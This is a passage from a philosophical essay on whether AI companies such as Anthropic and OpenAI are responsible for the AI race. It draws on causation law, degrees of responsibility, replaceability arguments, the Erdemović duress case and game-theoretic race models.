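Anthropic is harder to classify as a driver or a bystander, because its founders worked at OpenAI as AI development sped up. Kamm describes a driver who is thrown off the trolley and lands beside a switch. He is no longer driving, but if the five die, he will have killed them because he started the trolley. Kamm thinks he is permitted to turn it. The case fits Anthropic's founders quite well when they left OpenAI, but less well after they trained their own frontier models, because they were then driving again.

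### Dilemmas of one's own making

Someone who makes two promises that can't both be kept must break one, and the conflict is his own fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* calls such a dilemma self-imposed, and contrasts it with dilemmas that the world imposes on people who have done nothing wrong. The philosopher Alan Donagan thought a person could put himself in a position like this where every option was wrong. Others think there must still be a right thing to do. Thomas Hill holds that each person should "act rightly from that point on."

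Hill's view seems better for practical purposes. If a driver has ignored a warning about his brakes, we still want him to steer toward one person rather than five. Likewise, a company that helped start the AI race isn't obliged to leave it for that reason alone. If staying really is the least harmful option, the company's role in starting the race is no reason to choose a more harmful one.

Having helped create the danger doesn't give a company extra permissions either. Thomson once imagined that the surgeon in the transplant case had caused his five patients' organ failures himself, so that he would become their killer if he did nothing. She thought he still had no more right than any other doctor to cut up a healthy patient to save them. A company that feels guilty about the race may therefore have a stronger motive to win it safely, but it has no more right than a newcomer to use risky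 means.

Hill's advice also assumes that the person has stopped making the problem worse. The man with two promises, for example, isn't making a third. But an AI company that stays at the frontier may put new pressure on its rivals with every model, then cite their haste as a reason to train the next one. To act rightly from now on, the company must also avoid recreating the dilemma, as far as it can.

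People who choose the least bad option in a dilemma may still owe something to those they harm. Philosophy Talk's *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Ambiguity* (2005) reports that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who defends the existence of moral dilemmas, holds that they must compensate for the damage or minimise it. Even someone who rightly breaks a small promise to help a person in need should make it up to whoever they promised, an example the encyclopedia takes from W. D. Ross.

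The debt is presumably larger when the person was at fault. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a careful motorist named Bill kills a sledding boy he couldn't possibly have seen. Bill may feel terrible guilt, but he did nothing wrong. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic can't say they were unaware of the danger, because they were discussing it from the start. They might still have judged reasonably, given what they knew, that taking part would help.

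Compensation is a poor remedy here because nobody could pay it after human extinction. A company that helped create the danger has to meet any resulting obligation beforehand, and the least demanding way to start is with a warning. In 2016, according to the Journal's account, Amodei argued that it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest expectations about AI to the public, and that on sensitive matters it would be better to tell the government first. He has since become one of the most outspoken people on the risks. A frank warning from someone who builds the technology is valuable, but it requires little of a company if the company changes nothing else.

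Thomson thought the driver owed much more, and should turn the trolley on himself before turning it on the workman. For a company, the nearest equivalent is to give up profit, market position or, in the end, its own frontier programme before exposing others to additional risk. Anthropic made a sacrifice of this kind when it held back Claude in 2022, which Perrigo thinks probably cost it billions of dollars. But if Anthropic's founders share responsibility for the race, the sacrifice partly makes up for a danger they helped create, and they deserve less credit for it than a newcomer would.

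Shaver also suggests that someone who would never turn the trolley toward himself could decide that he is the wrong person to choose, and find someone who isn't compromised in that way to weigh the reasons. An AI company could do the same by giving outsiders the power to refuse its next training run, which goes well beyond letting them inspect it.

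## Causation when someone else would have done it

In everyday language, premise 1 is "If we don't do it, somebody else will." David Krueger used this sentence in testimony published by openparliament.ca to explain why AI companies keep racing. He also mentioned the desire to make a lot of money and said that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity.

The sentence is a prediction about what rivals will do, and people draw two conclusions from it. The first is that the company may as well carry on, because stopping would change nothing. The second is that the company wouldn't really be responsible if its AI caused a catastrophe, because the catastrophe was coming anyway. Lawyers and philosophers have tested the second conclusion on much simpler cases than the AI race, and it does badly.

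### Where the but-for test fails

The obvious way to tell whether an act caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the most common explicit test of factual causation in the criminal and injury law of English-speaking countries. The test is appealing because when we blame people, we usually care whether their act made a difference.

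The standard counterexample to the but-for test is overdetermination, where each of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. In the version given by Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Alice and Cynthia shoot Ben at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Ben would have died without Alice's shot, so by the but-for test she didn't cause his death. The same is true of Cynthia, so the test implies that neither of them killed him.

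Now suppose Cynthia fires a few seconds earlier, and Ben dies before Alice's bullet reaches him. Cynthia, not Alice, killed him. But Ben would have died without Cynthia's shot, so under the but-for test she didn't cause his death either. Lawyers call this preemption. A company that builds a fatal system just ahead of its rivals is in Cynthia's position. If "someone else would have done it" showed that the company didn't cause the deaths, it would also show that Cynthia didn't cause Ben's.

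Describing the outcome more precisely could rescue the test, but it would count too many people as causes. Without Cynthia's shot, Ben would have died a few seconds later, so she did cause his death at that exact moment. By the same reasoning, a doctor who keeps a dying patient alive from Monday until Tuesday causes the patient's death on Tuesday, and we don't say that the doctor caused the death.

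When two culpable people each do enough to cause a harm, courts always hold both liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even though the but-for test would excuse them both. Courts almost always hold a culpable person liable even when the other sufficient cause was natural, such as an avalanche. In preemption cases, they hold the person who caused the harm first liable, and not the person who would have caused it next. The "someone else" in the AI argument is another developer, the kind of backup cause that helps a defendant least.

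Another legal rule helps the companies more. Courts generally won't say that an act caused a harm if it lowered the probability of that harm, even if the harm would not have happened without it. By analogy, a company whose work made a catastrophe less likely would have a good reply to anyone who blamed it for one. But that reply depends on premise 4, which compares the risk added with the risk removed, so it isn't enough to show that a rival exists.

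### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test that handles both shootings, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright 2001) states that a condition contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. Lawyers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

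Under this test, an act was a cause if it belonged to a group of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the group would not have been enough without it. For example, if two fires merge and burn down a house, one sufficient group contains the first fire, oxygen, fuel along its route and a house still standing, but not the second fire. Without the first fire, the rest of this group would not burn the house down, so the first fire was a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause.

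If an early fire destroys a house before a late fire reaches it, the late fire was not a cause. Any set of conditions in which the late fire is enough to destroy the house must include the house still standing when that fire arrives, and it wasn't. The late fire would have been enough if the early one had not happened.

The test also covers contributions that are too small to do the harm alone. In a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners had each let a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench ruined a landowner's property. No single mill's sewage was necessary or sufficient for the damage. The court held that although no single mill had caused the injury, "All of the defendants did cause it." Wright's test gives the same result, because one can pick a group of mills whose sewage is just enough to do the damage, so that each mill is needed for the group to do it. A race among AI companies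 could be similar if it takes several of them to create the pressure that makes everyone careless.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) complains that Wright never properly defines "sufficient". In an example they both discuss, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright says the poison was not a cause, because the sufficient group of conditions must include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking already guarantee her death, however she dies. If the group has to include her being alive, perhaps it should also include her lack of immunity and the fact that nobody gave her an antidote.

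Halpern prefers to write down a model that lists the relevant variables, their possible values and how the variables depend on one another. People can then argue about whether it is the right model. In another of Wright's examples, one defendant releases 15 units of waste and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. For Halpern, whether the smaller release was a cause depends on what the other defendant could have done. If that defendant could only release 15 units or none, the smaller release was irrelevant. If that defendant could also have released four, the smaller release counts as a cause, because the 13 units could then have made the difference between injury and no injury. A model in which AI companies can only build or not build may therefore give a different answer from one in which they can also slow down.

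Halpern and Wright agree, though, that David killed Pamela. On either approach, a company whose system causes a catastrophe is a cause of it, however close its rivals were.

### Degrees of responsibility

Some people will accept this and still feel that a company with many rivals is less responsible than a company that acted alone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure degrees of responsibility. If an agent's act was a cause of the outcome, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If the act wasn't a cause, the degree is 0.

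Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. Five voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, at which point any one of the remaining supporters could change the outcome. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, *k* would be 0 and each winning voter's degree would be 1. Suppose instead that three companies release dangerous systems at the same time, any one of which would cause a catastrophe alone. Two companies would have to hold back before the third one's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/3.

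| Agent | But-for test | Wright's test | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A winning voter, 6–5 | Cause | Cause | 1 |
| A winning voter, 11–0 | Not a cause | Cause | 1/6 |
| One of three companies causing the same catastrophe together | Not a cause | Cause | 1/3 |
| A company that causes it first, with two rivals close behind | Not a cause | Cause | 1/3 or 1 |
| A rival that would have been next | Not a cause | Not a cause | 0 |

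The company that gets there first can have either of two degrees of responsibility, depending on which imaginary situations we allow. If we have to imagine that neither rival built its system, *k* is 2 and the degree is 1/3. If we instead hold fixed the fact that the rivals' systems did no damage, the catastrophe depends on the first company alone and the degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same ambiguity in the case of two children throwing rocks at a bottle, and allow either answer.

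The numbers are not shares of a fixed amount of blame, since the six winning voters in a 6–5 election have a degree of 1 each, for a total of 6. The formula would also make a strange moral defence, because a company would become less responsible every time another reckless competitor appeared. Ten companies that could each cause a catastrophe alone would score 1/10 each. Halpern admits that the definition is naive and mentions that a score of 1/2^*k* sometimes fits our intuitions better, which would give 1/4 for each of three companies. More importantly, Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which they think moral judgments need.

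Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility, taking into account what the agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10, his expected responsibility given what he knew.

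Suppose a company's system will cause a catastrophe, and the company thinks it equally likely that it has no close rivals or two. If its degree of responsibility is 1 with no rivals and 1/3 with two, its degree of blame is the average, 2/3. If the company were certain it had two rivals, its degree of blame would be only 1/3. However, Chockler and Halpern point out that we may want to base blame on what the agent *should* have known, as we would for a doctor who never checked a drug's side effects. A company's confidence that someone else is about to build the same system is therefore a poor excuse if the company hardly looked into it.

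### Deciding beforehand and blaming afterwards

Some legal economists have argued that someone who carelessly starts one of two fires, either of which would have destroyed a house, shouldn't be liable, because the law shouldn't encourage people to waste resources trying to prevent inevitable damage. Wright (1987) replied in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* that the damage isn't inevitable when the person acts, because nobody yet knows about the other fire. He added that putting out only one fire might have been wasteful, but putting out both would not have been.

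Wright's point about the unforeseen fire hardly applies to AI companies, because they know who their rivals are. But his point about putting out both fires applies very well. If someone else would have built the same system, stopping one company may achieve little, but stopping all of them could still achieve a great deal.

Wright also distinguishes the risk an act creates from the harm it causes. In a Tennessee case, a guest died in a fire at a hotel that lacked the fire escapes required by law. The owner was not liable because the evidence showed that the guest would not have tried to use one. Wright notes that the owner had still increased the danger to everyone staying there. So an AI company can act wrongly by taking a terrible risk, even if a rival's system causes the catastrophe.

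When a company is still deciding whether to build, it matters whether someone else would build anyway. Anyone who cares about results has to compare what will happen if the company builds with what will happen if it doesn't, and the second forecast has to include what its rivals would do. Philosophers disagree about how much this should count.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one person's plate of beans. The next week, the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when many tiny harms add up to a serious one, we should count each person as doing a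 fraction of it, even if nobody can notice that fraction.

Glover's bean example is a good answer to an AI company that says its own contribution is too small to matter, but it is less helpful against one that says somebody else would have done the same thing. In response to that second claim, Glover considered Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. A scientist who thinks this way refuses to work on terrible weapons even if a colleague will do the work instead. Glover cared too much about consequences to let this principle settle the matter, but he also thought people overlook the side effects of refusing, such as the example it sets. Derek Parfit later argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm on its own.

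Bernard Williams's 1973 case of George is closer to the situation of someone offered a job at a frontier AI company. George is a chemist with a family to support and little hope of finding work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that refusing won't close the laboratory. If George turns the job down, it will go to a man with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research more keenly.

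Williams thought utilitarians would have to say that George should obviously take the job, and he thought they were wrong. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that a theory attacks George's integrity if it treats his deepest commitments as one more item in the calculation. The usual reply is that George's integrity matters much less than the people those weapons might kill. I don't see how the case alone could settle this, but it shows that a person can accept everything the colleague says about the replacement and still have a reason to refuse.

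George would also help by doing the job slowly. A careful company can't do the same, because it has to keep up with its rivals to stay at the frontier. It also adds a competitor when it enters the race, whereas George fills a vacancy that another chemist would have filled anyway.

In his 2014 paper "Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference", William MacAskill argued that someone who wants to do good may do more of it in a lucrative and morally controversial career than in a charity, if they give away much of what they earn. If they refuse the job, somebody else will do roughly the same work and probably donate much less. By taking it, they therefore add only the difference between the harm they do and the harm their replacement would have done, while most of their donations would not otherwise have been made.

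MacAskill applied the same reasoning to good work. A charity worker is also replaceable, and deserves credit only for the good they do beyond what the next candidate would have done. An AI company that relies on replaceability should apply it to the good it does too. If rivals would soon match its models, perhaps its safety researchers would do much of their research elsewhere if it closed. The company can answer that rivals are less likely to match its care than its technical skill, but it needs evidence about both.

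### A soldier in a firing squad

In July 1995, after the Bosnian Serb Army attacked the enclave of Srebrenica, Bosnian Muslim men were taken to several sites and executed. Dražen Erdemović belonged to a Bosnian Serb unit, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*. He confessed to shooting prisoners in a firing squad, and said he had acted only because his own life was threatened. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) sentenced him to ten years in prison.

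His appeal depended partly on duress, the defence that someone forced him to act by threatening him. In October 1997 the judges ruled three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, according to the ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997). Two judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, feared that criminals could otherwise give their subordinates impunity by threatening them. They also thought soldiers should resist such threats more than civilians, and that a court could show mercy through a lighter sentence. The chamber sent the case back because Erdemović had not understood the charges when he pleaded guilty. He then pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and received a five-year sentence.

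The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, dissented on duress. In his opinion, published by the ICTY, he set four conditions for the defence: the threat must be severe, there must be no adequate escape, the act must not be out of proportion to the threat, and the accused must not have brought the situation on himself. Someone who kills an innocent person to save his own life may never meet the third condition. But Cassese thought the killer might meet it if it was "highly probable, if not certain" that others would have killed the victim anyway.

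Cassese gave the example of a driver who unknowingly brings prisoners to a place of execution. The executioners tell him to shoot one of the prisoners or be killed, so that he can't report the crime without implicating himself. The prisoners will die whatever he does, so if he refuses, he will die too and save nobody. Cassese didn't think the law could require him to refuse.

Even this dissent does little to excuse AI companies. Cassese gave weight to replaceability because the driver would lose his life for nothing, and did not treat it as enough on its own. An AI company that stops, by contrast, loses money and influence. Companies that helped start the race would also struggle to meet his fourth condition. Cassese warned that a court might find it too speculative to say that the victims would have died anyway, which is a serious problem for a forecast about superintelligence.

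A defender can fairly object that the companies say their work makes everyone safer, while the driver saves only himself, so the companies aren't asking to be excused. If that is true, this is a much better defence than duress, but it again depends on premise 4 rather than on the fact that somebody else would have done it.

### How replaceable a leading company is

A rival that builds the same thing later, or builds something different, is only a partial replacement. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The leading American companies are closer to one another than that, so if only one stopped, the others would probably build equally capable models within months.

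But these figures measure how far behind a follower is while the leader is still developing new models. Followers can see which methods work before they spend money on them. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reasoning models worked well, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one about four months later. Without OpenAI's example, DeepSeek might have taken much longer.

In the forum exchange about Anthropic, one participant guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, AGI would arrive five to ten years later, because most other developers were following their lead or pursuing dead ends. Another said that breakthroughs often come from a handful of people whose ideas were unpopular at the time, and doubted that somebody else would have had the idea for GPT a month later. A defender of Anthropic expected its departure to make little difference to the other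 companies. The first and last views are compatible, since one company can be easy to replace even if the three leaders together are not.

If rivals would replace only part of a company's work, closing the company would still slow the field. As a made-up example, suppose a company does a fifth of all frontier research, and its rivals would make up 80% of that work if it closed. The field would then lose 4% of its research, or about two weeks of progress a year. If the rivals made up only half, the loss would be 10%, or more than five weeks a year. The real effect could be larger if the company also sets the pace for everyone else, or smaller if its best researchers moved to a rival.

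How much rivals could make up for a company's withdrawal depends partly on computer chips, because they can buy any chips the company gives up. In testimony to the Canadian committee, published on openparliament.ca, Krueger said the companies are wrong to think nothing can stop the race, because governments could intervene in the supply of chips. He argued that if nobody could obtain huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them, the race would not continue at anything like its current pace. A company that says someone else would do the work is therefore partly predicting what governments will allow.

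A rival arriving a few months later would matter by the companies' own standards, since Anthropic's latest postponement for safety work lasted only about two months. Whether the delay is good depends on what the rivals do with the time, and a company that has left the frontier may have less influence over that.

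## When each company's best choice makes everyone worse off

Rival companies watch one another, and each decides how fast to go partly by guessing how fast the others will go. The trolley problem leaves this out, because the trolley's speed doesn't depend on what the person at the switch does. In the argument for continuing, a company treats its rivals as the runaway trolley, a danger it can steer but not stop. If three companies reason this way, each sees itself as the bystander, while the other two see it as part of the trolley.

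Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its basic lessons is that people can each make their best choice, given what the others do, and still all end up worse off than they could have been by cooperating. The trolley problem can't illustrate this, because only one person in it makes a choice.

### Harm that people do together

In his 1984 book Reasons and Persons, Derek Parfit claimed that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set, even if it does no harm alone. He applied this claim to two killers like Alice and Cynthia, who shoot Ben at the same moment. Neither killer makes the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but Parfit thought it was a mistake to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

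Without a limit, this claim would let us count anyone among the people who together cause a harm, even an uninvolved passer-by. Parfit limited the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group includes Alice and Cynthia but not the passer-by.

Suppose three companies, one careful and two careless, are each training a system that could cause a catastrophe. If all three held back, none of their systems would pose a danger. If only the two careless companies held back, the careful company's system would still carry some risk. All three therefore belong to the group that creates the danger, including the careful one, even though the others are worse.

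Parfit still thought people should consider what others will do. In another of his examples, a hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people standing on a platform to lift them out. You are one of five people available, but you could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. Parfit thought you should save the ten, since the other four will rescue the miners without you. So on his view, a company can argue that its presence lowers the risk, but it can't conclude that an act wasn't wrong just because the act made no difference.

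The legal philosopher Donald Regan described a related problem in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The table shows how good each result is for the world.

| | Poof presses | Poof doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff presses** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't press** | 0 | 6 |

If neither Whiff nor Poof presses, the total is 6. If only one presses, the total falls to 0, so neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Each has done the best it could given what the other did, yet the total would have been 10 if both had pressed.

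Neither of them is selfish, since they share a single set of payoffs. Similarly, AI executives who cared only about humanity's survival could each be right that stopping alone would make things worse, yet they could still be making a collective mistake by all continuing.

### Two payoff tables

Real companies also have conflicting interests. In the next two tables, companies A and B can each stop or race, and invented numbers rank the results for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's ranking comes first in each cell and B's second.

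The first table is a **prisoner's dilemma**:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A prefers to race, because 4 is better than 3. If B races, A still prefers to race, because 2 is better than 1. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had stopped.

The second table is a **stag hunt**, named after a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag if they work together, but are tempted to chase a hare alone:

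| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A still prefers to race if B races, but prefers to stop if B stops. The only change is that each company now prefers having no race to winning one.

The advice depends on which game the companies are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop is worth little, since each company gains by breaking it whatever the other does. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with fines or limits on chips, or the companies have to deal with each other often enough that cheating today loses them cooperation later. In a stag hunt, each company will keep its promise as long as it is confident that the other will, so inspections and reliable information may be enough.

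The worse it would be for a company to stop alone, the more confident it needs to be that the other will stop too. If we treat the numbers in the stag hunt as amounts and not just rankings, A should stop when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to stop. If stopping alone were worth −5 to A instead of 1, A would need to think B was more than 87.5% likely to stop. Two companies that both want to stop could therefore keep racing because they distrust each other.

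Sources disagree about which table fits AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the first, arguing that any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI systems, uses both: it treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out and rejects the prisoner's dilemma case for racing. It argues that racing increases several risks, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, racing isn't always the best response to what a rival does. The subtitle of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly suggests that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

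The answer probably depends on what a company believes about its own system. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it, has nothing to gain from winning and should prefer that nobody race. Someone who trusts their own company to build it safely may prefer winning to stopping, because winning would bring the benefits of AI sooner. A company's confidence that it will be careful, which is central to the argument for continuing, can therefore turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma and make an agreement harder to reach.

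### How racing affects care

The tables offer only two choices, but companies also decide how careful to be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied that decision in their 2016 paper "Racing to the Precipice". In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus care. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe.

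A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses care of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity reduces care, while a larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's care equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to overtake by being reckless.

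The table gives the average risk of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know its position only slightly improves its chance of winning by taking less care, but a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to take much less care to stay ahead.

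These percentages describe the model and are not forecasts. If enmity (*e*) falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions, and the risk falls from 50% to zero. Enmity here means dislike of a rival's *safe* victory, such as the fear that a dictatorship will build AI and keep it under perfect control. That fear may well be reasonable, but in the model it makes disaster more likely because the team takes fewer precautions in order to win.

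The model also gives a reason not to start a new company to compete with careless ones. When nobody knows any team's capability, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%. However, the teams in the model all have the same values and can't influence one another's practices. A defender of Anthropic can fairly object that the model leaves out the Race to the Top, the main way the company hopes to lower the risk.

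The model's teams also choose once and can't react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, which are all they care about. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with pacing, in which firms that are level keep in step with safety knowledge, and a leader that gets too far ahead pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

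If the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern, and if it is high, the only stable pattern is pacing, where both firms keep pace with safety. A pattern is stable if neither firm could gain by changing only its own behaviour. At levels of danger in between, both patterns are stable, and as in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Even selfish firms might slow down. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they paced. Pacing is then better for both if racing brings a constant risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year. But pacing still may not be stable, because a firm that pulls ahead also takes profits from its rival.

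In this model, secrecy is dangerous because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge increased the risk, but the teams in their model couldn't respond to what they learned. Real companies do respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide on this point. It suggests that outside evaluators could make an agreement easier to keep by seeing what a company has built before the product goes on sale.

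*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how a series of sensible choices can add up to a bad result. In each round, a player earns more by being unsafe, whatever the opponent does. Two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so a single round poses no dilemma. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that risk. Once the risk exceeds about 13%, both would have done better to be safe, even though being unsafe looked better in every round. An AI company that compares itself with its rivals one model at a time could overlook the accumulating risk in the same way.

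### What others will do and what all could do

Suppose a company is convinced that everyone should stop but that its rivals won't. Should it stop anyway? Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter raised a similar question about a single person in their 1986 paper, "Oughts, Options, and Actualism".

Professor Procrastinate has been asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time, so the best result would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could. That would be the worst result, because someone else will write an adequate review if he declines. Should he accept?

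Jackson and Pargetter said the professor should not accept. Their view, called actualism, is that what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later. Possibilists think he should accept, because that is part of the best course open to him. They object that actualism lets him escape a duty through his own laziness. Actualists reply that an editor who followed the possibilists' advice would end up without a review. They can add that the professor still ought to accept *and write*, so he hasn't escaped criticism.

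Actualism is more plausible when the later choices belong to other people. The professor could choose to write the review, but one company can't make another stop. On a motorway where everyone is speeding, a driver who suddenly slows to the legal limit may cause a crash. The driver may be right to keep up with the traffic for now, even though the drivers as a group are going too fast. But that doesn't excuse a driver who speeds up, or who refuses to slow down when the others offer to.

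Regan proposed a rule that fits this case. Each person should be ready to cooperate with whoever else is willing, and the cooperators should then produce the best result they can, given what the non-cooperators do. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, they both press the button. If Poof is asleep, Whiff doesn't press it. The rule requires people to find out who is willing before assuming that others won't cooperate.

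Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, considers an argument that Anthropic should stop as an example to the others. It starts from the idea that people who reason alike tend to choose alike. If you play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, you can expect the copy to do whatever you do. The only possible outcomes in the table are then 3 for both or 2 for both, so you should stop. Perhaps a company should likewise act on the policy it wants every company in the race to follow.

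Carlsmith replies that some current and potential competitors appear unwilling to join even a coordinated effort to avoid the race. Their decisions don't depend on the kind of reasoning that would lead Anthropic to stop, so Anthropic can't treat them as copies of itself. Against a rival that will race regardless, Anthropic gets 1 by stopping and 2 by racing. Carlsmith acknowledges that some theories might imply that a company should follow the policy its reckless rivals would adopt if they were wiser, but finds this less natural. In the forum exchange about Anthropic, one participant took a similar position on nuclear weapons, supporting mutual but not unilateral disarmament.

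This is a good answer to the claim that a company must stop regardless of what its rivals do, but a weaker answer to the claim that it should stop together with those who are willing. Suppose three leading companies would slow down together and a fourth, seven months behind, would not. The fourth company limits how long the others can safely wait, but they can still use part of their lead to work on safety. The reply also depends on which rivals would race regardless, and what they said when Carlsmith joined Anthropic may no longer be a good guide.

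Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else might build it anyway, but he supports global restraint until people understand much better how to build it safely. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shares freely.

Joining the race with a plan to leave when it becomes too dangerous is like Professor Procrastinate accepting the review with a plan to write it. If the company would not in fact leave, an actualist should judge the decision to join by what would happen if it stayed. Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out at the right time, and is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company accepting crippling commercial costs. A company can use actualist reasoning to justify not trusting its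 rivals, but a critic could use the same reasoning to argue that outsiders shouldn't trust the company's promises.

### Contributions that seem to make no difference

A company might accept all this and still object that its own restraint would almost certainly change nothing. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's 2011 paper "Do I Make a Difference?" considers the same objection from people who buy factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, so that every twenty-fifth purchase triggers another order and the rest have no effect. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has already sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer. On average, that is one chicken per purchase, the same as if each purchase were certain to cause one more chicken to suffer.

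Kagan thought this reasoning covered every case in which many acts together do harm. If a thousand tiny increases in an electric current take somebody from comfort to agony, he argued, at least one of them must make a difference the person can feel. Julia Nefsky replied the same year that there may be no exact point at which the pain gets noticeably worse, just as there may be no single grain that turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If so, there is no decisive step whose probability we could estimate.

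Kagan's approach suits AI companies fairly well, because there are few of them and each is large. Suppose one company's decision to stop has a 10% chance of persuading governments to impose a limit on everyone that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%. Stopping then lowers the risk by two percentage points on average, even though it will probably achieve nothing. In the earlier calculation, those two points belong in *b*, the value of stopping as an example. A company with a 20% chance of being first gained three points by staying, so stopping would be better if the extra speed from staying added more than one point to the risk.

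But the approach helps only if there is a real chance of changing the outcome. A voter who knows that one side is ahead by a million votes can't multiply the stakes by a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, because the true chance is far lower. Similarly, a company with good evidence that governments won't act regardless of what it does should use a probability much smaller than 10%.

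In a 2017 paper, "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference", Nefsky offered another explanation of why such contributions matter. An act can help to bring about a result that doesn't depend on it, as long as the result might fail to happen because too few people act that way. If many people are each adding a little water to a tank for people dying of thirst, your cupful can help while they might still collect too little, but it is no longer needed once the tank is full.

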